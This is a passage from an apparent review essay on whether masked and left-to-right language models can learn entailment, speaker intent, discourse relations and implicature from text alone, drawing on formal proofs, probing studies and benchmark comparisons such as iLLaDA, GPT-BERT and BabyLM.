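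They gave their imaginary learner more help than any collection of text could. It can ask an oracle that is always correct whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After a finite number of questions, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A separate procedure, which cannot consult the oracle, then compares two representations and decides whether the expressions are equal in any context where both are valid.

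The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. "2+6" and "4+4" get the same position, so the second procedure only has to check whether two positions match.

Learning meaning from text alone can fail when the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of small programming languages. Every program contains a number $n$ and tests whether $n$ is less than $M$, a number that is fixed for the whole language, unknown to the learner and possibly infinite. Suppose the learner asks about values of $n$ up to 1,000 and finds that the test is always true. $M$ could be infinite or it could be 1,001, and the results would differ for every $n$ from 1,001 upwards.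 The same uncertainty remains above any larger number the learner asks about, so no learner can get every language in the family right.

This proof makes the demanding assumption that the learner must handle numbers of any size without error. If $n$ could not exceed a million, the learner could find the relevant value of $M$ with about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range. A person who could only run the programs one at a time would also never be sure that $M$ was infinite, so the difficulty isn't unique to learning from text. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold.

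They mostly take the value of an expression to be its conventional meaning, but add that the proof still holds if the value is the speaker's intent and the oracle provides information about intents. The learner then fails because the number of contexts is unlimited, even though it has information about intents. The proof therefore gives little support to the claim that text alone does not show what speakers mean. It also does not depend on masking, because the learner queries the oracle instead of predicting words.

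### Entailment from sentence probabilities

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, challenge the third premise. They prove that, under certain assumptions about authors, the probabilities of texts are enough to determine which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "Mia has two cats" entails "Mia has a cat".

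Their simplest theorem assumes that authors choose at random among the sentences they believe, with equal probability. Write $p(xy)$ for the probability that a text begins with sentence $x$ followed by sentence $y$. Then $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

If $y$ is true whenever $x$ is, an author who has just written $x$ is as likely to add $y$ as to repeat $x$. If $y$ is sometimes false when $x$ is true, some of these authors can repeat $x$ but cannot add $y$, so $p(xy)$ is lower than $p(xx)$.

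An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that only three sentences exist, that "a cat" means at least one, and that authors are equally likely to believe that Mia has no cats, one or two:

| Number of cats | Sentences the author believes | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Mia has no cat" | 1 |
| 1 | "Mia has a cat" | 1 |
| 2 | "Mia has a cat", "Mia has two cats" | 1/2 |

Only an author who believes Mia has two cats can write "Mia has two cats. Mia has a cat." The probability of this text is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/12. The probability of "Mia has two cats" twice in a row is also 1/12, and because the two probabilities are equal, "Mia has two cats" entails "Mia has a cat." Reversing the sentences to "Mia has a cat. Mia has two cats." still gives a probability of 1/12. But "Mia has a cat" twice in a row has a probability of 1/3 + 1/12, or 5/12, because authors who believe she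 has one cat write it too. These probabilities differ, so "Mia has a cat" does not entail "Mia has two cats."

Someone who knew no English could reach these conclusions by counting patterns in texts. They would learn which sentences follow from which, but they would not learn what a cat is.

Real authors do not choose true sentences at random, so a second theorem assumes what Merrill and colleagues call Gricean speakers. These speakers balance two of the aims behind Grice's maxims, informing the reader and being brief. For an author with beliefs $w$, the probability of a text $z$ is

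$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp(\alpha I(z; w) - c(z))$$

where $I$ is the information that the text gives the reader about $w$, $c$ is the cost of producing it (its length, for instance), and $\alpha$ sets how much the author cares about informing the reader. The test for entailment becomes

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where $\$$ marks the end of a text. The left side compares adding $y$ after $x$ with stopping there. If $x$ entails $y$, adding $y$ tells the reader nothing new, so only its cost matters. The same is true of writing $y$ twice, so the two ratios are equal. The researchers later published a correction, because a pair can also pass the test if $y$ nearly contradicts $x$.

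A perfect language model would know all these probabilities, but a real one has to estimate them. Merrill and colleagues calculate that estimating them by simple counting would require about $10^{10}$ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the amount used for GPT-3, and ten million times as many for ten-word sentences. A neural network can do better than counting because it generalises to sentences it has not seen. However, people rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to improve a model's estimate of $p(yy)$.

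The theorems show that one side of a relation can reveal something about the other, contrary to the third premise. But they show only how to recover literal meaning. They assume that authors follow Grice's principles, and the learner does not have to work out any implicature. For example, the equation offers no way to find out that "Some athletes smoke" usually suggests that not all do.

A broader theorem shows that any relation between the meanings of sentences can be recovered from text probabilities, provided that differences in the relation always change the probability of some text. Similar reasoning might extend to intents, which also influence what people write. However, the theorem does not show how to recover the relation, and there may be no practical way to compute it.

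### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the second test to GPT-2, Llama 2 and several other left-to-right models, using standard collections of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, including MNLI. The models' probabilities distinguished entailed sentences from others well above chance, though far from perfectly, and models that predicted text better also tended to do better on the test. In one model tracked through training, performance on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

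In theory, writers avoid redundancy, so an entailed sentence should be an unlikely continuation. The researchers were surprised to find that the models gave entailed sentences relatively high probabilities, so the test worked in reverse. The original direction worked better only for some special cases, notably sentences built with "and" and "or".

To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and online answers for sentences that the preceding five sentences already entailed. After checking by hand, they found between 2 and 19 such sentences per thousand, depending on the source. Gricean speakers would produce at most a few per hundred thousand. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions. One reviewer, for example, complained of a lemon in a beer and added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a verdict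 on oysters after several sentences about their texture and taste.

Merrill and colleagues consider two explanations for the reversal. Writers may repeat themselves in case the reader missed something, but a version of the test designed to cancel this effect still worked in reverse. They prefer the explanation that reasons make a conclusion easier to take in, so writers are more likely to state a conclusion after giving reasons. This could account for the reversal, but not for the cases where the original direction worked better. They also acknowledge that the models' probability estimates may have been wrong.

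A shallower explanation is that entailed sentences often share words and topics with the sentences before them, which makes them likely continuations. Merrill and colleagues compared their results with a baseline based on sentence length, which would not rule out the effect of shared vocabulary. Bender and Koller cite earlier work in which much of a fine-tuned BERT's success on MNLI came from using overlapping words as a clue, and the model scored below chance on examples where this clue was misleading. The 2024 results show that sentence probabilities in real models are related to entailment, but leave some doubt about whether the models represent entailment itself.

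The test requires the probability of a whole sentence, which a left-to-right model provides directly and BERT does not. Researchers would therefore need another method to look for the same knowledge in a masked model. The difference is only practical, because the text a masked model learns from contains the same evidence.

### Inferring the author's beliefs and goals

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) offers a reply closer to pragmatics. An author's beliefs and goals influence words throughout a document, so a model that infers them from the opening can predict the rest better. Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of what an author believes, wants and intends, and that these affect their predictions.

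Andreas demonstrates the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its articles are by authors who believe one set of statements, a third are by authors who believe a different set, and the rest are by authors who believe both, even where the two conflict. He trained a small left-to-right network on 10,000 articles without indicating who wrote which. A simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state at the fifth token. When he started the network from the average state for the first type of author, 89% of its output was consistent with that type. The network had learned to distinguish the authors only because this helped it predict their statements.

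Andreas points to similar effects in models trained on real text. In an earlier study by Alec Radford and others, a network learned to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and it distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. In another study, describing the person answering the questions as a careful professor raised a model's share of truthful answers from 38% to 58%.

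The same reasoning applies to the octopus, O. Bender and Koller consider it hopeless to reconstruct intents without some way of forming and testing guesses about them, but O can test its guesses against B's later messages. If O supposes that B is annoyed with A, B's next message will usually make this more or less likely. The test is imperfect because different intents can lead to the same message, but O can test again each time B writes.

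Andreas's examples show that text can teach a model about authors, but they involve only simple attributes. Reviewers usually state their opinions openly, and none of the experiments requires the model to infer an implicature. Andreas describes the representations as narrow slices that are useful for particular tasks. The weak-signal argument still applies to learning about intents.

Masked training also rewards a model for inferring what the author believes. A hidden statement in the middle of an encyclopedia article depends on the author's beliefs as much as the next statement does, and a masked model can use the text on both sides as evidence about the author. Andreas also relies on experiments with BART and T5, which learn by restoring damaged text, a task closely related to masking.

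Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for intents closer to ordinary pragmatics. In the test messages, someone shares something they have made and wants either appreciation or criticism. Both versions of a message end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," but in the sentence before, the sender either expresses pride or asks for blunt comments. Kwon trained a probe on some wordings and tested it on others. The probe identified the intent 99% of the time in the base versions of two left-to-right models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier given only which words occurred did no better than chance.

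These senders more or less state what they want. Kwon also wrote messages in which the reader has to infer what the sender wants, for example from whether the object is a birthday present for the sender's mother or a portfolio piece. On these messages, the probe was right 87% to 95% of the time across six models, but these models had been post-trained, and the word-based classifier reached 65%. The results for base models therefore support Andreas's claim more strongly for stated intents than for implied ones. A model may also fail to act on the information the probe finds. After post-training, the same small Qwen model still offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted only appreciation.

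### A limit on what one utterance reveals

The most recent formal argument on Bender and Koller's side concerns intent directly. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate how well any system could recover what a speaker means from an utterance without its context. Let $M$ be the intended meaning, $U$ the utterance and $C$ the context. The uncertainty about $M$ that remains once a listener knows $U$ has two parts:

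$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

The first part is the ambiguity that remains even for someone who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume this is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The second part is the ambiguity that knowing the context would remove. They prove that if the two parts together are large, no representation of the utterance is enough to recover the meaning reliably, even if a perfect learner produced it from infinite text.

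For example, "It's cold in here" could be a request to shut the window, a request for a blanket, a reason for leaving or a plain remark. If all four are equally likely given only the words, the uncertainty about the speaker's intention is two bits, and no system that sees only the words can be right more than a quarter of the time.

Unlike the case of the coconuts, the theorem is about pragmatic competence, but its importance depends on what counts as context. Cheng and Cotterell include the earlier conversation. A language model that reads a transcript receives that conversation along with the utterance, so the limit for the utterance alone does not apply to it. If the line before was "Shall I shut the window?", little uncertainty may remain about what the speaker meant. The model still lacks context that nobody wrote down, such as tone of voice or the sight of someone shivering, but so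 does a person reading the same transcript.

The theorem also limits how well a system can interpret a particular remark, but not what it can learn about interpretation in general. Novels, for instance, often describe the room, the speaker's manner and the listener's reaction, so a model could learn from them how circumstances change what a remark conveys. It could then apply this whenever a text describes the circumstances.

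The limit applies to every representation of the utterance, so it is the same for masked and left-to-right models. The models differ, though, in which surrounding text they can use. If a story continues "Sam got up and shut the window", a masked model can use that sentence when processing the remark about the cold, but a left-to-right model can't.

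## The argument that masking is not the limit

The evidence against masking comes mostly from models like BERT, which have at most a few hundred million parameters and learn with a fixed 15% of the tokens hidden. Masking doesn't require a small model or a fixed share. The largest masked diffusion language models have more parameters, and the share of tokens hidden during their training varies from none to all. If masking itself kept models from learning discourse and pragmatics, these models should perform worse than left-to-right models of similar size, and masked models should also perform worse when researchers train both kinds on the same text. Most comparisons so far favour masking or show little difference, but few of them test discourse or pragmatics.

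### The masked diffusion loss

Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, use a simple version of the method. For each stretch of text, the training program draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and hides each token with probability $t$. The network predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones, as BERT does. The program then divides the loss by $t$:

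$$L_{\text{diff}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

As before, $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the random choices of $t$ and $M$. (In the left-to-right loss, $t$ numbered the positions in the text. Here it is the hidden share.)

Dividing by $t$ gives the different shares of hidden text similar weight in the total. In a text of 100 tokens, a $t$ of 0.1 hides about 10 tokens, and each counts ten times. A $t$ of 0.8 hides about 80 tokens, and each counts 1.25 times. Both add up to about 100. Without the division, the cases with most of the text missing would dominate the total.

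To generate text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over a series of steps. The word "diffusion" comes from image generators that learn to turn random noise into a picture. Here, hidden tokens take the place of the noise.

### Why the loss bounds the probability of a text

The left-to-right loss is exactly the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives a text. The diffusion loss is an upper bound on that quantity, so lowering it raises the minimum probability that the model can give the text. The bound exists because the probability of a text can be computed by predicting its tokens in any order.

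The probability of the two-word text "good morning" can be calculated in two orders. It is the probability of "good" in first place times the probability of "morning" after it, and also the probability of "morning" in second place times the probability of "good" before it. A masked model can supply all four numbers because it accepts any pattern of hidden and visible words. A perfect model would give the same product in both orders, but a real model's predictions are not fully consistent. If the two products are 0.10 and 0.16, a generator that chooses between the orders by tossing a coin produces "good morning" with a probability of 0.13, which has a negative logarithm of 2.04. The diffusion loss is the average of the two separate negative logarithms, 2.30 and 1.83, which is 2.07. Such an average is never smaller than the negative logarithm of the average probability, so the loss is always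 an upper bound on the generator's negative log probability.

Longer texts have more possible orders, but the reasoning is the same. A generator that fills in $T$ tokens one at a time passes through every number of hidden tokens from $T$ down to 1. When $n$ tokens are still hidden, a random order is equally likely to have left any particular set of $n$ positions, and equally likely to fill any one of them next. Each prediction should therefore count with a weight of $1/n$, divided by the number of such sets. Drawing $t$ uniformly and dividing by $t$ gives exactly this weight:

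$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\, t^{n}(1-t)^{T-n}\, dt = \frac{1}{n}\binom{T}{n}^{-1}$$

On the left, $t^{n}(1-t)^{T-n}$ is the probability of hiding one particular set of $n$ tokens and no others. On the right, $\binom{T}{n}$ is the number of sets of that size.

BERT masks a fixed 15% of tokens, so in a stretch of 512 tokens it always has about 77 to predict and is trained on only one of the 512 stages of this process. It could have a low loss at that stage and still produce nonsense with 400 tokens missing. BERT's loss therefore sets no bound on the probability of a whole text.

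Merrill and others proved that an ideal language model's probabilities are enough to work out which sentences entail which others. A perfectly trained masked diffusion model would have the same probabilities, because its predictions would agree whatever order it filled in the words, and the bound would become exact. In principle, it could therefore learn anything from text that an ideal left-to-right model could. The proof doesn't cover how much text or how large a network either model would need.

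### Hiding a whole sentence

With 15% of the tokens hidden, most blanks have visible words from the same sentence around them, so grammar and nearby vocabulary help a great deal. A model would have to rely more on discourse if the whole sentence were missing and it had to infer what the sentence might say from the rest of the passage.

At a fixed 15%, this practically never happens. If each token disappears with a probability of 0.15, a 12-token sentence disappears completely with a probability of $0.15^{12}$, or about 1.3 in ten billion. Under the diffusion scheme, the probability is

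$$\int_0^1 t^{12}\, dt = \frac{1}{13}$$

The difference is less useful than it looks, because whole sentences are hidden mostly when $t$ is high. When all 12 tokens are hidden, $t$ averages 13/14, so about 93% of the tokens in the text are hidden on average. That leaves little context for inferring anything.

A missing sentence is more instructive when the rest of the text is still mostly readable. The probability that a 12-token sentence is fully masked while $t$ is below one half is $0.5^{13}/13$, or about 1 in 106,000. If all sentences were 12 tokens long, a training run on 12 trillion tokens would still contain about nine million such cases. The model also learns from the far more common cases in which half or three quarters of a sentence is masked.

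Left-to-right training offers something similar at every sentence boundary, where the model must predict the first word of the new sentence from all of the text before it. This is an advantage for learning how one sentence leads to the next. Masked diffusion gives a model less practice at that task, but more practice at using the text that follows.

### Predicting hidden words separately

Critics of masking also object that a masked model guesses each hidden word separately. Suppose "It was late, ___ we went ___" can be completed only with "so" and "home" or with "but" and "out", and that the two pairs are equally likely. With both words hidden, the model can do no better than give "so" and "but" a probability of one half each in the first blank, and "home" and "out" the same in the second. If it fills both blanks in the same step, half of its sentences will have the wrong connective for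 their ending, such as "It was late, so we went out".

The mistake comes from filling both blanks at once. If the model fills in "so" first and then predicts the second blank, it can give "home" a probability close to one. The bound on the probability of a text assumes that the model generates text this way, one token at a time. Developers often have a model fill in several tokens per step because it is faster. To reduce such mistakes, Nie and colleagues keep only their model's most probable predictions at each step and leave the other tokens masked until later steps.

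A model that guesses hidden words separately can still learn that "so" goes with "home". It learns this whenever training hides one of the words and leaves the other visible. Even at BERT's 15% masking rate, exactly one of the two is hidden about 26% of the time, while both are hidden only about 2% of the time. The objection therefore applies more to generating text than to what masking can teach.

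### Masked models with billions of parameters

Nie and colleagues trained iLLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 12 trillion tokens. It has more than 20 times as many parameters as the larger BERT and had no left-to-right training. They used the same masked loss to train it to follow instructions, making 12 passes through 25 billion tokens of instructions and answers. They masked words in the instructions as well as the answers, so the model sometimes had to use a reply to restore part of the request.

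They compared iLLaDA with its predecessor, LLaDA, and with Qwen2.5 7B, a left-to-right model from 2024. They also included Dream 7B, which other developers had made by continuing to train Qwen2.5 with masking. The averages cover eight tests for the base models and seven for the instruction-tuned ones:

| | iLLaDA | LLaDA | Dream | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Masked | Masked | Left-to-right, then masked | Left-to-right |
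| Tokens (trillions) | 12 | 2.3 | 18 + 0.6 | 18 |
| Average, base model | 63.9 | 51.1 | 61.4 | 63.3 |
| Average, instruction-tuned | 67.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 77.1 |

The base models of iLLaDA and Qwen2.5 perform about equally well. iLLaDA did better on exam questions and on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (71.3 against 63.9), while Qwen2.5 did better at writing code. Part of iLLaDA's small overall lead comes from how the researchers scored multiple-choice questions. They revealed the tokens of each answer in order of the model's confidence and added up the log-probabilities, instead of comparing the answers by the likelihood bound. This raised iLLaDA's scores on two of the eight tests by 0.6 and 2.3 points, and without it the lead would be about 0.3 points.

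After instruction tuning, iLLaDA scored ten points below Qwen2.5. Nie and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not. This is plausible because the two base models scored evenly, but nobody has tested it by giving iLLaDA the same reinforcement learning.

These results count against the idea that masked training stops being useful at some modest level of ability. They are weaker evidence about the training objective, because the two models also differ in data, design and the amount of text they were trained on. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing power to train a matched left-to-right model.

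The tests are also unsuited to settling a dispute about pragmatics, because none was designed to measure knowledge of discourse relations or implicature. They cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. BBH includes a few related tasks, such as recognising sarcasm, but the comparison uses only its overall score. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short description, is the most relevant to how sentences follow one another. Qwen2.5 scored 79.0 on it and iLLaDA 76.6. A gap of 2.4 points between models with different training data is weak evidence that iLLaDA is worse at discourse, but the result does not support the opposite view.

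Masked diffusion may have an advantage when text is scarce. Nie and colleagues cite experiments in which masked diffusion models overtook left-to-right models after many passes over the same text, and others in which they kept improving through 96 passes over a billion tokens. This is probably because each pass hides different words, so the model has new words to predict in a sentence it has already seen. If discourse relations provide only a weak training signal, the extra passes could help a model learn them.

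### A masked model that began as a left-to-right one

The largest model in this line has 100 billion parameters, but it is hard to interpret because it was not trained from scratch. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, converted it from Ling-flash-2.0, a finished left-to-right base model.

The conversion divides the text into blocks, and the model predicts the hidden tokens in one block while all the earlier blocks are visible. If each block contains a single token, this amounts to left-to-right prediction. Bie and colleagues therefore began with one-token blocks and enlarged them to 4, 32, 64 and eventually 4,096 tokens, at which point the whole text was a single block and the model was an ordinary masked diffusion model. They made the change gradually because, they explain, an abrupt change of objective often makes training unstable and destroys much of what the model knew. After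 long training in the single-block form, they shrank the blocks again, for example to 32 tokens, because smaller blocks make generation faster.

LLaDA2.0 shows that a large model can switch to masked prediction and remain useful. It can't show that masking teaches a model of that size about discourse, because the model may have learned what it knows from left-to-right prediction before the switch. According to Bie and colleagues, masked diffusion models trained from scratch mostly had 8 billion parameters or fewer and still lagged behind the best left-to-right models. They attribute this largely to less training data and less mature software.

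Small blocks also change what the model can see when a whole sentence is hidden. Suppose that a 12-token sentence lies within one block of 32 tokens and that the program draws the hidden share for that block uniformly. The whole sentence is then hidden 1 time in 13, as before, but all of the text in earlier blocks remains visible. The model is therefore often trained to predict a sentence from the text before it. However, it can no longer see later blocks, which removes part of what distinguishes masking from left-to-right training.

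### Training both ways on the same text

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues made the controlled comparison that is missing for the large models. They trained 38 models with between 210 million and 1 billion parameters on educational web pages, using up to 100 billion tokens in the main runs. Masked and left-to-right models of the same size had the same architecture and were trained on the same texts in the same order. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on twelve datasets covering four kinds of task: classifying sentences or sentence pairs, labelling individual words, finding answers in a passage, and retrieving documents that match a query. They repeated the fine-tuning with six learning rates and five random starting points because results for such models often vary from run to run.

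Masked training usually worked better than left-to-right training. Its advantage was clearest in classification and question answering, at all three model sizes, and largest in question answering. In document retrieval, the left-to-right models narrowed the gap as model size increased. In labelling words, they matched the masked models, except at 610 million parameters, where they were clearly better.

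The left-to-right models also learned faster. They were ahead for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 training steps in classification and question answering, and for the first 20,000 in retrieval. The masked models in this comparison predicted only 40% of the tokens, so this early lead is expected if the number of predictions per text matters most at the start. The masked models later caught up and usually moved ahead.

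These results are difficult to use to judge the two objectives. During fine-tuning, all the models could attend to words on both sides. The masked models had always done so, but the left-to-right models had to learn it from labelled examples in at most 1,000 steps. Their lower scores could reflect a lack of training in using the words to the right more than a lack of knowledge.

Another experiment supports this interpretation. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took two finished models with 610 million parameters each, one left-to-right and one masked, and gave both 22,000 more steps of masked training. The former left-to-right model caught up with the other in question answering and retrieval, and surpassed it in classification. Masked training fairly quickly supplied whatever the model had lacked, and its earlier training left it with no lasting disadvantage.

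None of the four kinds of task isolates implicature or discourse relations. MNLI, a classification task, and ReCoRD, a question-answering task that requires a model to follow a news article, both test many abilities at once. The experiments do contradict a general claim that a left-to-right model understands text better than a masked model of the same size trained on the same text. A critic of masking would have to argue that discourse and pragmatics are exceptions.

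### Switching between objectives

For a fixed amount of computation, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got the best results by training a model first on left-to-right prediction and then on masking. A model that spent the first quarter of training on left-to-right prediction reliably outperformed one trained only with masking. Even a model that spent three quarters of its steps on left-to-right prediction did about as well as the masking-only model. Starting with left-to-right prediction also made the results less sensitive to the share of tokens hidden during masking.

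Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, tried a similar change of objective on masked models that had already been trained on general text. They continued training these models on biomedical text. Some models used masking throughout, while others switched to left-to-right prediction and then returned to masking for a phase one tenth as long. Both groups used the same data and the same amount of computation.

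The detour helped. On eight French medical tasks, the smaller model (about 150 million parameters) averaged 61.6 with the detour and 58.9 without it, while the larger model (about 350 million) averaged 64.2 and 63.0. On eleven English tasks, the gains were only 0.3 to 0.8 points. The researchers think the English gains were smaller because the English model had probably seen medical text before, so it had less to learn.

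To find out where the gain came from, they repeated the French experiment while preventing some of the network's 22 layers from changing during the left-to-right phase. Freezing the lowest eight layers removed the gain, but freezing seven layers in the middle did not. The left-to-right phase had therefore improved the early stages of processing, and returning to masking did not undo this.

One of Touchent and de la Clergerie's tests has some bearing on discourse. They inserted an invented medical fact into documents of 512 to 8,192 tokens and trained a probe to detect, from the model's summary of the whole document, whether the fact was there. The probe was right 62% of the time for the models with the detour and 52% for those without it. The difference was largest when the fact was in the middle of the document. They suggest that masking trains a model on too few positions, so the model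 represents some parts of a long document poorly.

This is the best evidence in these comparisons for a weakness of masking that could affect discourse, since a model cannot relate two distant sentences if it has not retained information about one of them. But detecting a fact is much easier than relating it to another. The proposed cause is also too few predictions per text, so hiding more tokens or training for longer might have the same effect as changing the objective.

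Changing the objective does not always work. Touchent and de la Clergerie describe a study by Orion Weller and others, who trained matched masked and left-to-right models on up to 1.7 trillion tokens, then trained each on the opposite objective for another 50 billion. The differences between the two kinds of model remained. The added training was only about 3% of the original amount, while Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues added 22,000 steps, about half the original training in their experiment. This may explain the different outcomes, although the studies also used different tests.

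### Models that learn both ways at once

GPT-BERT, which won the BabyLM competition in 2024, trains a single network on both masked and left-to-right prediction. It shifts its masked predictions by one place, so that the output at each position predicts the next token, as in a left-to-right model. The same parameters can then work in either mode, using the words on both sides of a blank in masked mode and only the earlier words in left-to-right mode.

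For the 2025 competition, Charpentier and colleagues trained three versions as baselines. One received 15 left-to-right examples for every masked one, one received equal numbers, and one received 15 masked examples for every left-to-right one. They tested each version in both modes. The average scores on the competition's language tasks, after training on 100 million words, were:

| Training examples | Tested in masked mode | Tested in left-to-right mode |
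|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-to-right | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Equal numbers | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| Mostly masked | 63.0 | 57.8 |

In masked mode, a network that had spent only one sixteenth of its training on masked examples came within a point of one that had spent fifteen sixteenths on them. Most of what these networks learned must therefore have carried over from one objective to the other. If left-to-right training taught something that masking could not, the mostly masked network should have done visibly worse in both modes, but it did so only in left-to-right mode, where it had little practice.

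All three versions scored higher than a GPT-2 model trained only from left to right, which scored 55.4. But GPT-2 also has a different architecture and training procedure, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the objective.

The 2025 competition also included a masked diffusion model trained on the same 100 million words, described in *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training* (Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues, 2025). It won the award for language tasks in its track with an average of 58.4, although all three GPT-BERT baselines scored higher in masked mode. Kosmopoulou and colleagues suspect that the evaluation put their model at a disadvantage. It used the standard method for masked models, which hides one token of a sentence at a time and adds up the log-probabilities. This tests only the last stage of the process that a diffusion model learns.

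Their experiments also give a reason not to make too much of the likelihood bound. At this scale, the mathematically correct objective did not produce the best grammar scores. Sampling low masking rates more often, which reduced the average from 50% to 36%, raised the BLiMP grammar score from 77.9 to 79.1. In a preliminary trial with another way of sampling the rates, the weights that the bound requires gave a BLiMP score of 68.1, and almost removing one factor from those weights raised it to 79.5.

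### Entity tracking and EWoK

Two of the BabyLM tasks come closer to discourse than grammar tests do. EWoK tests world knowledge, and guessing scores 50%. Each item in the entity-tracking task has a description of people putting things into numbered boxes and taking them out, followed by a question about what one of the boxes contains. There are five options, so guessing scores 20%.

The scores for the different versions come from several places. Charpentier, in *Model Card for GPT-BERT Mixed*, and Charpentier, in *Model Card for GPT-BERT Masked Focus*, lists results in both modes for two of the networks. Gülbahar and colleagues and *Mask and You Shall Receive* give those for the other networks trained on 10 million words, and Kosmopoulou and colleagues compare their diffusion model with the evenly mixed network:

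| Training examples | Words | Mode | Entity tracking | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly left-to-right | 10 million | Left-to-right | 34.6 | 49.5 |
| Equal numbers | 10 million | Left-to-right | 22.3 | 50.2 |
| Equal numbers | 10 million | Masked | 40.0 | 49.9 |
| Mostly masked | 10 million | Masked | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Equal numbers | 100 million | Masked | 39.9 | 52.4 |
| Mostly masked | 100 million | Left-to-right | 30.8 | 51.6 |
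| Mostly masked | 100 million | Masked | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| Masked diffusion | 100 million | Masked | 40.8 | 51.8 |

On entity tracking, the mode in which a network was tested made more difference than its training. The evenly mixed network trained on 10 million words was close to guessing in left-to-right mode but got 40% right in masked mode, with the same parameters. The mostly masked network trained on 100 million words scored ten points higher in masked mode than in left-to-right mode. These results appear to contradict the idea that masking is bad for following a passage.

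However, the higher scores may not come from better tracking. In masked mode, the network evaluates each word using the rest of the proposed answer, so the words of a familiar phrase can make one another more likely whether or not the answer is true. The evenly mixed network also did no better in masked mode when trained on ten times as much text, which is strange if the ability depends on learning. Charpentier and colleagues report that entity-tracking scores in the competition often began high, fell during training and then rose again. A network can't track boxes before it has learned any English, so the early scores must reflect an accidental preference among the answers.

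The organisers have since removed every test item in which "nothing" is a possible answer, as *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) explains. A network that always gave this short answer a high probability would have been right whenever a box was empty. Scores on the 2026 leaderboard are much lower for at least some models trained on 10 million words. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists 19.1 for the official GPT-2 baseline and 15.8 for a small variant of GPT-BERT that reuses its layers, both below chance. These networks differ from the 2025 baselines, so the figures do not show how much the old items raised the earlier scores, but they make a score of 40% look less like evidence of understanding.

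Training on ten times as much text raised EWoK scores by about two points, while versions trained on the same amount of text differed by less than one point. Even with 100 million words, no version scored above 52.4, so the test cannot show which objective would teach world knowledge better.

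## Tests of whether models use context to infer relations and implicatures

Most of the comparisons so far rest on tests of grammar, world knowledge or several abilities at once. Pandia and colleagues aimed at something narrower: whether a model can use the surrounding text to choose a connective, and whether it picks up what a connective implies. They tested two sizes of BERT, two of RoBERTa and four of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that reuses one set of parameters in all its layers. All eight models had learned by masking, and none had any fine-tuning. (ALBERT had also learned to tell whether two stretches of text were in the right order.)

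### Connectives in ordinary text

Pandia and colleagues hid the one-word connective in each of 17,476 passages from the Penn Discourse Treebank. They counted a model as right if it gave the original word a higher probability than any of the 65 other candidates. The models were right on 42% to 66% of the passages, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family.

Accuracy varied widely between relations. RoBERTa-large, the best model, scored 79% on conjunction, where a word such as "and" or "also" adds a point. It scored 51% on concession, where "but" or "however" introduces something that goes against expectation, and 34% on result, where the word is "so" or "therefore". The models did well on conjunction partly because they tended to answer "and", which made up 48% of the smaller BERT's wrong answers and 34% of RoBERTa-large's. The smallest ALBERT rarely answered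 "and" wrongly, and it scored only 42% on conjunction.

People would also miss many of these connectives, since a passage often allows several. The scores therefore can't show how far the models fall short of a human reader. They also can't show which clues the models used when they were right.

### Cause or concession

To remove the easy clues, Pandia and colleagues adapted 30 pairs of items from an experiment on human reading. In one pair, Mr Brown plans to look for new glasses and new shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. One version continues with a blank and then "he now heads towards the optician that a friend recommended". In the other, he heads towards the shoe store. A reader expects him to go to the optician, so "so" or "therefore" fits the first version, and "however", "instead" or "nevertheless" fits the second. The wording is otherwise identical, and neither "optician" nor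 "shoe store" favours one kind of connective by itself.

The larger ALBERT models chose the right kind of connective in 40% to 70% of single items, but their pair accuracy was 3% to 30%. Three of the eight models got no pair right.

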